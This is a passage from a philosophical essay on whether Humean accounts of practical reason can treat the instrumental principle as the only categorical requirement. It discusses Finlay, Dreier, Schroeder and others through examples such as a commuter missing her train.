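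Hubin replies that an agent has a special relationship to the perspective built from her own values, and she surely does. If we tell Anna that she is neglecting something she cares about, we appeal to a concern she already has, whereas a guest who thinks etiquette is nonsense can dismiss a complaint about his grammar. But a criticism can be likely to move Anna without having authority over her. If she asks why she should act on her own values rather than someone else's, Hubin's theory can show which actions her values support, but not that she ought to take them.

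Some Humeans will say there was never anything more to explain. On his research page, Finlay (2022) contrasts the "robust" normativity that philosophers look for with a "merely formal" kind, and traces the difference partly to the motivated perspective from which someone makes a judgment. On this kind of account, Anna's ends would seem authoritative to her because she considers her options with those ends in view. That may explain why the demand to leave feels different from a rule of etiquette. It does not show that she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring, and a Humean of this kind does not think she would be.

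### Finlay's two tests

Hubin makes the instrumental principle trivially true in one sense of "ought". Finlay argues in *Against All Reason?* that there is no instrumental norm. On his view, it must be possible to violate a satisfactory version of the norm, and it must be reasonable to expect people to follow it. He argues that some versions meet the first condition and others meet the second, but none meets both.

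The tests can give different results. Suppose that the railway has just moved the 6.15 to platform 4 and that Anna has no way of finding out. A norm that required her to take whatever means are *really* necessary would require her to go to platform 4. She could easily violate that norm, but nobody could reasonably expect her to follow it. We can avoid this result by restricting the norm to means that the agent believes necessary. According to the review of Finlay's chapter in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, any plausible version will then be roughly that if someone intends an end, and believes that a certain action is the necessary means and that she can perform it, she ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

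Anna could reasonably be expected to follow that norm. Finlay thinks that she could not violate it. His argument begins with the observation that someone who intends an end intends to do whatever is necessary to achieve it. That is not yet enough, because the norm tells her to intend a particular action, and she might intend to do whatever is necessary without intending *that*. To close the gap, Finlay describes himself trying to spot a kitten in the dark:

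1. He intends to spot the kitten, so he intends to do whatever is necessary to spot it.
2. To intend something is for one's efforts in deliberation to track it as a goal.
3. He believes that he has to turn on the light in order to spot the kitten.
4. As long as he believes this, his efforts to do whatever is necessary will track the goal of turning on the light.
5. So his intention to do whatever is necessary *is* an intention to turn on the light.

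If this is right, nobody can have an end and believe that a means to it is necessary without intending to take that means. Anna must have given up on catching the train, stopped believing that she has to leave now, or formed the intention to leave. The instrumental norm would then have no combination of attitudes to prohibit.

### Whether we have to draw the inference

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts almost every part of this argument, including the claim that a norm must be possible to violate. Hubin's example of the person who refused to give Milgram's fake shocks gives that doubt some support, because she followed a norm that she could not have broken at the time. But she could break it on other occasions. Finlay concludes that nobody could *ever* violate the instrumental norm, and it is much less clear that such a norm could guide anyone.

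The reviewer mainly objects to the fourth step. Finlay's intention to spot the kitten will lead him to the light switch only if he combines it with his belief about the light. Combining them in the right way means drawing the inference and forming the intention to turn on the light, which is exactly what the instrumental norm requires. Failing to draw the inference may be irrational, but the argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

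This seems right about people who are distracted. Someone might stumble around a dark cellar looking for a kitten, knowing that he needs the light, and think of the switch only when a friend mentions it. Finlay could answer that until then the man did not believe, in the relevant sense, that he needed the light. But Finlay would need some evidence for this besides the man's failure to reach for the switch.

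Anna's case is different because she has connected her end with her belief. She knows that going home means leaving now, and she stays. Finlay's most natural reply is that she no longer intends to catch the train. But suppose she has told her children to expect her at seven, has not rung to say she will be late, keeps looking at the clock, and will be cross with herself at 6.16. Her plans for the evening still depend on the train. It seems more accurate to say that she is failing to carry out her intention than that she has dropped it. If so, the instrumental norm passes both of Finlay's tests.

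### What it is to want something

Finlay's companion paper about desire leaves more room for Anna. It argues against Thomas Nagel and Korsgaard's claim that Humeans cannot explain why we are moved to take means at all. Suppose I am thirsty, so I put a coin in a vending machine. Nagel thought this needs explaining, because thirst alone does not move anyone to put coins in slots, and adding a belief about vending machines does not explain how the belief and the thirst combine. Korsgaard added that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends and is not moved to take them. If our being moved is just a fact about human psychology, its agreement with reason looks like a lucky accident. They conclude that we must be able to respond to a norm that does not depend on desire.

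Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that they have misunderstood what it is to want something. Both assume that wanting an end involves some motivation towards it. This cannot always be motivation to *do* the end, because many ends, such as my children being happy or the Chicago Cubs winning the World Series, are not actions I can do. So wanting an end must involve motivation towards *making it so*. But to believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it would help to make the end so. Motivation towards the end is therefore already motivation towards the believed means, and no further norm is needed to connect the two.

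Finlay suggests that the coin in the slot seems puzzling because we have described the action unhelpfully. If someone asked what I was doing at the machine, I would probably say "getting a drink". I would be no more likely to say "putting in coins" than "pushing small metal disks through a plastic slot", though both are true.

Finlay uses an example to explain how someone can be motivated towards an end without pursuing it. Jason is in love with his brother's wife, Libby, but he is a decent man and never flirts with her or lets anyone suspect. When he is offered a job abroad, it crosses his mind that he would be far from Libby, and he counts this against the job before recoiling from the thought. Finlay holds that wanting an end consists in mental activity of this kind, aimed at helping the end along or protecting its prospects. This activity usually comes before action, but it need not lead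 to any.

On Finlay's account of desire, if Anna wants to be at home and believes that she has to leave to get there, she must feel some motivation to leave. That explains why Korsgaard's unmoved being sounds so strange. But the motivation may be too weak to get Anna out of her chair, in which case, on this account, another motivation has outweighed it. Most people would add that Anna is making a mistake, and the account does not explain why it is a mistake.

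Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He holds that wanting something partly consists in being disposed to want whatever one believes would lead to it. Other desires can override this disposition. A man may think that he can win his mistress's love only by swimming the Hellespont, but stay on the shore because he knows he would drown. But someone who lacked the disposition would not really have the desire, or would not really believe that the means would work. Since anyone with beliefs and desires already has the disposition, Pigden sees no need for a norm requiring it.

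Pigden may be right about that, but a norm could still require us to *act* on the disposition. A polite man is disposed to answer letters but may still leave one unanswered. Similarly, Anna may be disposed to take the means to her ends but fail to do so this evening, even though she has no stronger desire that would excuse the failure. People can violate a requirement to exercise a disposition on a particular occasion, so Pigden's argument does not rule out such a requirement.

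### A requirement for each desire

On Finlay's view, Anna still has a reason to leave. *Against All Reason?* opens by distinguishing a view about where normativity comes from, that it depends on desire, from a view about what we ought to do, that we ought always to take the means to satisfying our desires. Critics assume that a Humean who accepts the first view must rely on a general norm to take the means to our ends, which does not depend on any particular desire. Finlay relies on no such norm. Anna's wish to be at home gives rise to a requirement to leave, and her wish for a quiet evening gives rise to a requirement to do whatever a quiet evening takes. If she loses either desire, she is no longer under the requirement that came from it.

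*Oughts and ends* (Finlay 2008) explains instrumental requirements by starting from the "ought" we use in predictions, as in "the train ought to be here by now", which Finlay interprets in terms of probability. An instrumental "ought" is the same word with a phrase such as "in order that she gets home" attached, so it concerns what is likely, supposing she does get home. On this theory, even the moral "ought" is instrumental, but speakers leave the end unmentioned for rhetorical effect.

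We can grant that there are facts of this kind and still worry, as with the would-be murderer and his axe, that they are too ordinary to count as requirements. If such a fact becomes a requirement on the murderer because he wants to kill, then Quinn's radio example raises the same problem again. Finlay considers this objection in *Responding to Normativity* (2007), asking how it could follow from someone's being motivated to bring something about that he has a reason to do it. His argument there concludes only that our *responses* to reasons depend on desire. As he acknowledges in his summary, he must still get from the nature of these responses to the nature of reasons.

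Strictness is also a problem for accounts that start from desires. People want many things that they sensibly do nothing about, such as expensive cars, so a desire by itself gives them at most a reason, which other reasons may outweigh. Anna's case is different because she *intends* to catch the train. A desire-based account can explain why she has a reason to leave, and why it is a strong one if she badly wants to be at home, but it cannot easily explain why she goes wrong by not leaving, however mild her wish, as long as she keeps the intention.

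### Error theorists and the word "reason"

Error theorists about morality have a particular interest in explaining instrumental reasons without appeal to a categorical requirement. Pigden reads Mackie as holding that moral facts would have to be able to move any rational agent who became aware of them, whatever she wanted, and that no facts can do this. An error theorist who also had to deny that Anna has any reason to leave for her train would lose many supporters.

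Jonas Olson, a recent defender of error theory, answers the argument by reducing instrumental reasons to ordinary facts. On his view, when we say that Anna has a reason to leave in order to get home, we mean only that leaving would help to bring about something she wants. We do not claim that there is a further relation of "counting in favour", whereas, according to the error theorist, we do claim this when we make moral judgments. On this account, the parity premise fails because instrumental reasons lack the feature that makes moral reasons suspect.

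Pigden makes the difference precise. We usually speak as if a reason related three things: a fact, an agent and an action. The timetable, for example, is a reason for Anna to leave. Pigden thinks a Humean should add a fourth, the agent's ends, so that the timetable is a reason for Anna to leave *given her end of getting home*. Even if she has that end, it does not follow that the timetable is a reason for her to leave, full stop, because having the end does not turn a four-part relation into a three-part one. This also handles the case of the would-be murderer, who has a reason to sharpen his axe given his end but may have no reason to do so beyond that.

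The reduction works only for an error theorist who does not think it is a fault to lack the motivation to take the means to one's ends. Richard Joyce, another error theorist, seems to think it is. Finlay lists him among the Humeans who consider it both irrational and a fault. But facts about trains and desires do not imply that Anna is at fault. If Joyce says she is, he needs a standard of rationality that applies to her, and the critic can ask whether that standard has authority over people who do not care about it.

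Pigden himself thinks that no standard of this kind is the correct one. People call each other irrational for many reasons, and often move from one standard to another in a single conversation. The common law long treated suicide as a sign of an unbalanced mind. Economists expect a rational person to look after her own interests, but disagree about how far she may discount the future. Someone else might call a comrade too stupid to see that the Party matters more than his ego. Pigden doubts that any fact could make one of these standards right and the others wrong. He makes an exception only for the dispositions that come with having beliefs and desires at all, which he thinks need no norm.

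A Humean who accepts all this need not conclude that morality is a myth. Finlay agrees with Mackie and Joyce that nothing has absolute authority, but denies that moral judgments presuppose such authority. He compares them to judgments about motion. Someone who says that a cart is moving speaks truly if it is moving relative to the road, even if he believes that motion is absolute. Similarly, we can speak truly when we say that a villain has a reason to stop, relative to the ends we have in mind. Finlay adds that such a reason matters to the villain only if it connects with something that motivates him. This view preserves much moral talk, but it leaves the villain subject to a requirement that he has no cause to care about, much as Foot's view does.

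### Reasons that any desire would support

All of these replies assume that if reasons depend on desires, then no reason is certain to apply to everyone. Schroeder questions this assumption. *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder 2007) starts with the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. A Humean thinks that desires help to explain every reason in this way. Someone like Liz, who does not care about morality, other people's pain or what anyone thinks of her, is a problem for this view. If torturing children is wrong, then surely she has a reason not to do it, but no desire of hers seems to supply one.

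Schroeder's answer begins by distinguishing a reason from the conditions for its being a reason. On his view, Ronnie's reason is just that there will be dancing, and Ronnie's desire to dance is a background condition. Such a condition need not be part of the reason, just as the conditions that must hold for a person to be president of the United States are not parts of the president. Many philosophers would instead say that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing *and that he likes to dance*. If so, nobody else could have exactly that reason, and no reason could be a reason for everyone.

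This allows several desires to support one reason. Susan wants a cup of coffee, and there is coffee in the lounge. She also wants to discuss a new idea, and philosophers gather to talk wherever there is coffee. Given either desire, the coffee in the lounge is a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost one of them. If there were a reason that *any* possible desire would support, everyone with desires would have it, and nobody could escape it by giving up a particular desire, though a desire would still explain it in each case.

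To make it plausible that there are such reasons, Schroeder argues that an action can promote a desire without being necessary for satisfying it. Suppose you want to be home by six and can take any of three roads. Timely will get you there on time but goes through an ugly part of town. Compromise is prettier and gives you an even chance. Scenic is as pretty as Compromise but is certain to make you late. You have some reason to take Compromise rather than Scenic, because it gives you a chance of being on time. This is true even if the chance is only one per cent. Schroeder thinks that if so small a chance is enough for a reason, it is not incredible that behaving morally does at least as much to promote nearly any desire. He grants that this claim needs much more defence.

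Pigden imagines a Martian mantis who can talk, likes to eat human brains, and cares nothing for any creature outside her own species. We could refuse to call her rational, but then moral facts would move every rational being only because we had reserved the word "rational" for beings who share our preferences. Schroeder's approach is more ambitious, since the mantis's own desires would have to give her a reason to leave us alone. Perhaps they do, because humans who trust her might help her get something she wants. But eating our brains promotes her desires far more directly. If the standard for promoting a desire is loose enough to give her a reason to spare us, it will also give her and everyone else reasons to do many terrible things.

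Her reason to spare us would also seem hopelessly weak by comparison. Schroeder replies that this objection assumes what he calls Proportionalism, roughly the view that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire. He rejects this view and thinks Humeans have no good grounds for it. If he is right, a faint connection with a desire might support a weighty reason. But a Humean who rejects Proportionalism has to explain the weight of reasons in some other way, without relying on the authority of morality.

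Similar attempts to find a desire-based reason for everyone tend to rely on what people are usually like. *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* considers whether a man called Max has any desire that would give him a reason to believe what a colleague has told him. If Max is like most people, he will not want to upset his colleague. Even if we stipulate that he does not care about people's feelings, he will probably still want to seem reasonable. Such answers are often convincing about Max, but they do not show that every possible agent has the reason, because some agents, such as the mantis, do not care about seeming reasonable.

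The idea is more promising for the instrumental principle than for morality. As Way's point about wasted attention suggested, Anna has something to gain, whatever she wants, from not keeping up plans she will never carry out. If she cares most about going home, leaving serves that end, and if she cares more about something else, dropping the plan frees her attention for it. So almost any set of desires would give her some reason to do one or the other. This is not quite a strict requirement, since a daydreamer might enjoy an idle plan more than anything she could do instead. But it would explain why the principle seems to bind people whatever they want, without giving it an authority independent of desire. The third step of the critic's argument infers that a requirement is categorical from the claim that it binds everyone, whatever they want. If Schroeder's suggestion works, that conclusion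 is true only in the sense that the requirement applies to everyone, which a Humean can accept.

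## Replies that accept exactly one categorical requirement

Other Humeans concede that the instrumental principle binds every agent whatever she wants, and that no desire gives it its force. But they think it is the only requirement of this kind, and that accepting it therefore doesn't commit them to a categorical requirement to rescue drowning swimmers. To answer critics who expect that accepting one such norm will lead to accepting others, they have to identify something special about the instrumental principle that moral requirements lack.

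Many philosophers at least feel that instrumental requirements differ from moral ones. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, observes that people commonly doubt that we have reason to do what morality requires, but hardly anyone doubts that we have reason to take effective steps towards our own ends. If Anna wants to get home and leaving will get her there, most people think nothing more is needed to show that she has reason to leave. James Dreier tried to explain why they are right.

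### Dreier's means/ends rule

In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), Dreier states a rule he calls M/E, that if you desire an end and believe that a certain action will achieve it, you ought to perform that action. Taken literally, the rule is too demanding. Under M/E, someone who wants a job in Alaska and believes that flying would get him there ought to fly, even if the fare is more than he would earn and he could travel free on a merchant ship. The rule also covers desires that people sensibly choose not to act on. Jollimore prefers to speak of goals, but thinks this makes little difference because Humeans use the word "desire" so broadly. A more careful rule would serve Dreier just as well, since his argument is about someone who has no rule of this kind.

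Unlike her, Carl lacks only a moral rule. He cares nothing for strangers and sees no reason to help the swimmer. If he came to want to be a decent person, and believed that decent people help, he would have a reason to go in after the swimmer, so adding a desire would be enough to make up for the missing rule.

Another version of Anna wants to get home and believes that leaving will get her there, but she never connects ends with means. We might try the same remedy and give her a desire to comply with M/E, which she believes she would do by leaving. But this only gives her another end and another belief about how to achieve it, and such combinations don't move her. A further desire to act on the desire to comply wouldn't help either.

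Dreier named this the Tortoise argument, after Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles offers him another premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding the rule of inference as a premise doesn't help, because he will not apply the rule.

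So M/E cannot get its force from a desire to follow it, as the critic says. But Dreier thinks the same argument shows why M/E is unique. We ordinarily give people reasons to act by pointing out how an action would serve their ends. That cannot work with someone who never connects ends with means, so accepting M/E is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all. Accepting moral rules is not, since Carl has no use for morality but we can still give him reasons to eat lunch or see a doctor. Dreier concluded that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

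### Receptivity to reasons

The regress does seem to show that the instrumental principle cannot work merely as one more end, but it could be something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an agent might regard it as a capacity that she exercises on her ends, and then ask why she should exercise it. This also counts against Peter Railton's argument, which used the regress to answer people who ask why they should comply with norms of practical rationality. Railton thought that people who ask this already show a commitment to instrumental rationality, since they are asking whether compliance would serve their ends, and that the regress stops them from dismissing the commitment as an optional end. Brunero (2005) rejects both Railton's account and Dreier's. He traces the regress to a higher-order commitment, involved in instrumental rationality, to *combine* willing an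 end with taking the necessary means. That would explain why adding another end doesn't help, and it leaves open whether there are other commitments of the same sort.

Dreier's claim of uniqueness also depends on an inference from what makes us receptive to reasons to what reasons there are. Even if nobody could act on a reason without being disposed to take the means to her ends, nothing follows about which ends she has reason to pursue. Similarly, a person must be able to read to learn anything from a timetable, but that doesn't determine what the timetable lists.

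The original Anna, moreover, has the rule. She takes the means to her ends all day, but this evening she fails to. If we tried to give her a reason to ring her children, we would probably succeed. So although we could not give reasons to someone who lacked the rule completely, this does not explain what is wrong with a single lapse.

### Jollimore's parallel

Jollimore compares Dreier's regress with a regress about belief, essentially the one in Carroll's dialogue. The Tortoise refuses to use *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", so we cannot argue him into believing anything in the usual way. We therefore have as much reason to call *modus ponens* indispensable for reasons for belief as to call M/E indispensable for reasons for action. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the only ultimate reasons for belief are deductive ones. For example, if Anna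 has a reason to believe that the 6.15 is running late, it is probably that the departures board shows a delay.

The Tortoise may still have reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Jollimore, I may have a reason to believe Q because I believe, with reason, both P and "if P, then Q", or because the available evidence supports Q. Either can give me a reason even if I am not disposed to draw the inference. On this view, the Tortoise has a reason to accept the conclusion but fails to respond to it. Similarly, a person who never connects ends with means might have reasons to act that she doesn't respond to.

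The comparison suggests a further doubt about Dreier's conclusion. Jollimore points out that purely formal methods of reasoning need something to work on, which some other method has to provide. Anna can use *modus ponens* to get from her beliefs to further beliefs, but that is not how she learned what was on the board. M/E likewise takes her from ends to means, and its being indispensable does not rule out some other way of assessing the ends. The Humean may answer that our eyes and ears supply us with beliefs, while nothing comparable supplies us with ends. That may be right, but it is the naturalist's original complaint that nobody has a special "sight" for ends, and the regress does not support it.

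Dreier could retreat to the claim that rejecting M/E is a deeper failure than rejecting morality. Jollimore compares someone who rejects moral reasons with someone who refuses to believe what scientists say there is good evidence for. Unless we define "scientific evidence" as compelling, it must be possible in principle to doubt rationally whether the sciences provide compelling evidence. We may think the doubter foolhardy and unreasonable, but Jollimore finds it a stretch to call him irrational, and thinks we could regard someone who rejects moral reasons in the same way. If so, the instrumental principle does differ from morality, but in much the way that *modus ponens* differs from the findings of science, and that difference gives us no grounds for doubting the findings.

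All of this is compatible with desires being relevant to reasons. Jollimore describes a view on which some things are worth pursuing whether or not we want them, some are not worth pursuing even if we want them, and others are worth pursuing only if we want them. Possible examples are, respectively, rescuing a swimmer, counting blades of grass and getting a window seat. A critic who holds this view can agree with the Humean about many ordinary reasons.

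### Beardman's brute norm

Stephanie Beardman defends the Humean in *The Special Status of Instrumental Reasons* (2007). She denies both that the instrumental principle follows from what it is to have an end and that purely instrumental considerations can support it. She concludes that the principle is a brute norm, one with no deeper explanation, and argues that a Humean account of reasons can accommodate it.

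The Humean claims that all of an agent's reasons depend on what she wants. A norm that connects means with ends is consistent with this claim, because it gives no reasons to anyone without ends and does not prescribe any ends. So a Humean can say that each of Anna's reasons for leaving depends on something she cares about, and also that she ought to take the means to her ends or give them up, whether or not she cares about doing so.

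Beardman's view avoids the step from receptivity to reasons that causes trouble for Dreier. But if Humeans may accept a norm without explaining it, so may everyone else. A moralist can say that the requirement to help the swimmer is also brute, which is roughly what Prichard thought about moral obligation. The Humean might reply that the instrumental principle is much more obvious, but many people find it just as obvious that cruelty is wrong. Beardman's view shows how a Humean can accept one categorical requirement, but the Humean needs something other than bruteness to rule out others.

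### Hubin on reasons and motivation

In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) proposes a feature that might set the Humean view apart. The view is attractive largely because it connects reasons with motivation. The connection must not be too tight, since people sometimes have no motivation to do what they have most reason to do, even when they know it. So the Humean can say only that people are moved by their reasons *in so far as they are rational*. Korsgaard objected that defenders of any theory can say that. For example, someone who thinks we have reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some hypothetical standpoint can add that ideally rational people are moved by such considerations.

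Hubin's answer relies on pure instrumentalism, his name for the claim that reasons for ends carry over to means. If nobody can sensibly deny this claim, the Humean can use it without begging the question. In one of the awkward cases Hubin tests it on, a hiker has run out of water in the desert, and the Devil offers him a pint of his favourite ale in exchange for his child's soul. Hubin says, much as Raz does about the hungry person, that the hiker has a reason to agree but much stronger reasons not to.

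In another case, a man longs for his estranged brother's respect, and a psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. Here Hubin would rather say that the man has no reason at all to accept. The man wants to gain his brother's respect in one of the usual ways, presumably by earning it, and the operation would not give him that. Hubin believes that once we describe ends in as much detail as the agent cares about, pure instrumentalism has no plausible counterexamples.

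Hubin compares the points of view from which different theories judge what people do. We can judge an outcome by how much happiness it contains, for example, or by whether people get what they deserve. An agent can understand either standard and not care about it. The Humean judges outcomes by what the agent herself values. Hubin holds that it is part of the concept of valuing something that it typically motivates. Dropping a glass typically breaks it, but that is not part of the concept of dropping a glass. So if Anna values being at home, she cannot dismiss our criticism by saying that she doesn't care about the standard we are using. If she cares about the end and still will not take the means, she violates a principle that everyone accepts. Hubin calls this charge of irrationality "unshruggable".

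He suspects that this is why moralists are so keen to convict immoral people of irrationality. Calling them immoral has had no effect, so the moralists want a stronger charge. But a charge of irrationality has its special force because we make it from the agent's own point of view. If we declare that rationality requires equal concern for everyone, the immoralist can dismiss rationality just as she dismissed morality.

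Hubin admits that people can be unmoved even by what they value, though he considers such cases anomalous. He only conjectures that no rival theory is as closely connected with motivation, and he does not try to answer the objection that the Humean conception of rationality isn't properly normative.

Hubin's point has another weakness as a reason for stopping at one requirement. His reasons are connected with motivation because they come from the agent's ends, and this has little to do with the particular rule that leads from ends to means. Any criticism that shows Anna she is frustrating her own purposes should have the same connection with her motivation, and she can frustrate her purposes in ways other than neglecting the means.

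### Candidates for a second requirement

Humeans can thus propose at least three differences between the instrumental principle and morality. Nobody can be given reasons without the principle, as Dreier argued. It draws on what the agent already cares about, as Hubin's account suggests. And its content is purely formal, since it demands no particular end. We can test these proposals on requirements that are neither instrumental nor obviously moral, such as consistency among intentions, coherence among preferences and prudence about one's own future. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, treat transitive preferences, consistent beliefs and non-akratic intentions as requirements of rationality. The table gives the results of the test, several of which need defending.

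| Requirement | Nobody could have reasons without it | Draws on what the agent now cares about | Demands no particular end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the means or give up the end | Yes, according to Dreier | Yes | Yes |
| Have consistent intentions | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Have coherent preferences | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent decides which differences matter |
| Be prudent about your future | No | Only if she cares about her future | Disputed |
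| Help a drowning swimmer | No | Only if she cares about the swimmer | No |

#### Consistent intentions

Suppose Anna intends to catch the 6.15 and also to have dinner with a friend in town at half past six, though she knows she cannot do both. There would be nothing wrong with *wanting* to do both, but it seems incoherent to intend both.

The instrumental principle does not explain why she may not have conflicting intentions. It requires her to take the means to each end, so she should intend both to leave for the train and to stay in town. That makes the conflict more obvious, but the principle does not prohibit it. She could satisfy the principle perfectly by planning carefully for both evenings.

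Consistency among beliefs does not seem to explain why conflicting intentions are incoherent. Wallace based the instrumental principle on the claim that whoever intends to do something believes it possible. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not cover conflicting intentions, because I can consistently believe that it is possible for me to go to the game tonight and possible for me not to go. If whoever intends to do something believed, more strongly, that she *will* do it, conflicting intentions would involve conflicting beliefs. However, Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to ride on autopilot. He may well not believe that he will stop, yet it would still be incoherent of him to intend to ride straight home as well.

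Consistency among intentions clearly concerns the agent's own purposes, and requiring it doesn't prescribe any end or settle which intention to give up. The requirement may even pass Dreier's test. Suppose someone takes means to her ends but sees nothing wrong with conflicts between her intentions, and we give her the further end of making them consistent. The instrumental principle then leads her to intend to drop the dinner. But she still intends to have the dinner, and this new conflict doesn't trouble her either. She might drop the dinner, but she wouldn't see her new intention as any cause to do so. She would respond to each reason we offered by making suitable plans, but the reason would never count for her against doing the opposite. Dreier might say that she is at least receptive to reasons, but if so, that receptiveness isn't worth much without consistency.

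The two requirements may have a common explanation. If Anna intends to catch the train, believes that she will catch it only if she intends to leave, and does not intend to leave, then either her belief is false or her intention will fail. If she intends both to catch the train and to go to the dinner, and believes that she cannot do both, then either her belief is false or one of her intentions will fail. Some philosophers now explain coherence requirements in general by the fact that the attitudes they prohibit cannot all succeed together. A Humean who likes this explanation could say that there is still only one requirement, to avoid combinations of attitudes that cannot all succeed, but she would no longer be defending the special status of means.

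#### Coherent preferences

Humeans usually hold that no preference is irrational. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) classes Humeans as extreme if they accept no further restriction on preferences. Moderate Humeans add that some patterns of preference are irrational, although no single preference is. The standard example is a trader with cyclic preferences who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the item he started with. Decision theory requires preferences to be transitive, so any Humean who accepts it is already a moderate and already accepts a requirement that isn't about means to ends.

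The requirement to have coherent preferences does not seem indispensable. Someone whose preferences were circular everywhere could still compare any two options and choose the one she preferred for the reasons that made her prefer it. She might keep trading in a circle and lose money on every trade, but we could give her reasons for each step. If she came to want coherent preferences, that desire could also lead her to change some of them. So Dreier's test excludes the coherence requirement, and a Humean who relies on it has to give up moderation. Hubin's test includes the requirement, because the trader's losses are losses by her own standards.

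It is harder to say whether the requirement is purely formal. The example of the man who wanted his brother's respect showed that two outcomes may differ for an agent because of how they come about. But then the trader can say that getting A back is different from having A at the start, and her preferences are no longer circular. If agents may draw such distinctions wherever they like, no pattern of choices breaks the rule. Otherwise, someone has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about, which looks like judging the preferences themselves. Broome has argued on grounds like these that moderate Humeanism is unstable.

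The moderate's best reply is that whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what she cares about. A trader who pays to trade her way back to what she started with has made no mistake if she really does care about the order in which she owns things, but she has made one if she doesn't, even though her behaviour looks the same in both cases.

#### Prudence

Prudence is harder to classify because philosophers mean different things by it. One version requires us to satisfy our own desires as fully as possible. Korsgaard calls this the egoistic principle, and notes that people who accept it often think it is just the instrumental principle. They say it prescribes no specific end, since by happiness they mean only the fullest realisation of the ends one already has.

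Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person desires her own happiness, the sum of everyone's happiness is desirable. But perhaps nobody desires the sum, and increasing it may require sacrificing my happiness. Similarly, satisfying my desires as far as possible may mean frustrating some of them, including a very strong one. A desire's strength gives it some initial weight but doesn't settle which desires I ought to act on when they conflict. A requirement to prefer the largest total goes beyond taking the means to my ends, and Korsgaard thinks it expresses a particular conception of what is good for a person.

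This also matters to Humeans who are not egoists. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot, "except where the extent to which we attain our ends is at stake". For Fehige, acting rationally means looking after the things that are dear to us as best we can, and most Humeans would agree. But "as best we can" requires comparing ends, and someone could take the necessary means to every end she pursued while neglecting what she valued most. So even the ordinary Humean view may contain more than the instrumental principle.

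Prudence in the other sense requires us to give weight now to what will matter to us later. People can clearly have reasons without it. Joseph Butler observed in his sermons that people sacrifice their greatest known interest every day to curiosity, love or hatred. We can still give such people reasons to do all sorts of things. There is also no regress, because a person who came to care about her future would thereby acquire reasons to save money.

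Prudence often draws on what an agent already cares about. Fehige describes a father who is repairing a dripping tap and not thinking about his children. They are still dear to him, because the thought of their being happy would please him if he had it fully in mind. My toothache next year may matter to me now in a similar way, although I never think about it. Some imprudence would then be a failure to look after what is already dear to us. But this criticism would not apply to somebody who pictured the toothache vividly and felt no concern. To say that she still makes a mistake, the Humean needs a requirement that does not draw on her present concerns.

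### A longer list without morality

It is therefore hard to justify accepting exactly one categorical requirement. Dreier's test may admit consistency among intentions, and Hubin's admits coherent preferences as well. The test of form admits both, and on a generous reading it also admits prudence. But Carl could satisfy all these requirements, planning consistently, ranking his options without circles, saving for his old age and never neglecting a means, and still walk past the swimmer. The critic may be right to suspect that accepting one requirement will bring in others, but those others may have nothing to do with morality.

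A Humean would do better to drop the claim that there is exactly one categorical requirement and say that the only categorical requirements are those that put an agent's existing concerns in order. This position still excludes moral requirements, and it is easier to defend than one that accepts only a requirement about means and ends. But her objection to moral requirements is now that they demand concerns some people do not have, and the critic will ask why reason can require us to order our concerns but never to acquire new ones.

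Prudence poses a difficulty for Humeans who accept only the instrumental requirement. Henry Sidgwick, who thought that prudence and morality were both principles of reason, saw that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for other people's, someone else may ask why she should give up a present pleasure for her own future. A Humean who insists that future pains count even for an agent who does not care about them has accepted that reason can demand a concern the agent lacks. A Humean who denies that they count has to say that a person who knowingly lets herself in for a year of agony, and feels nothing about it now, is making no mistake.

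## Whether being an agent brings more than the instrumental principle

Humeans who keep the instrumental principle still have to explain why it binds everyone who has ends. A popular answer is that responding to the principle is part of having an end. James Skidmore illustrates this with a man who announces that he is spending the weekend at the ocean. His only way of getting there is the last bus, which he knows leaves in an hour, but he hates the bus and will not take it. He still goes on talking happily about the beach, and after a while we no longer know what he means when he says he intends to go.

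On this account the instrumental principle is a constitutive norm, which means that something must be subject to it, or largely meet it, to count as an intention or an agent. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, describes the general strategy as justifying normative claims by showing that agents commit themselves to them simply by acting. Korsgaard compares action with building a house. Someone who asks why a house should give shelter has not understood what a house is. Anna is still an agent while she sits at her desk, much as someone who speaks English badly is still speaking English.

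The proposal also answers Schroeder's puzzle about jurisdiction. Nothing outside agents needs to have power over all of them, because anyone the norm doesn't apply to has no ends. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, adds that an agent who violates the principle still has to *accept* it, or she fails to understand what she is doing when she does one thing for the sake of another. If having ends subjects an agent to this norm, it may also subject her to others, including moral ones.

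### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street accepts a constitutive explanation of the instrumental principle but thinks that nothing moral follows from it. As a constructivist, she takes reasons to depend on what agents value. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. It says, roughly, that something is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons.

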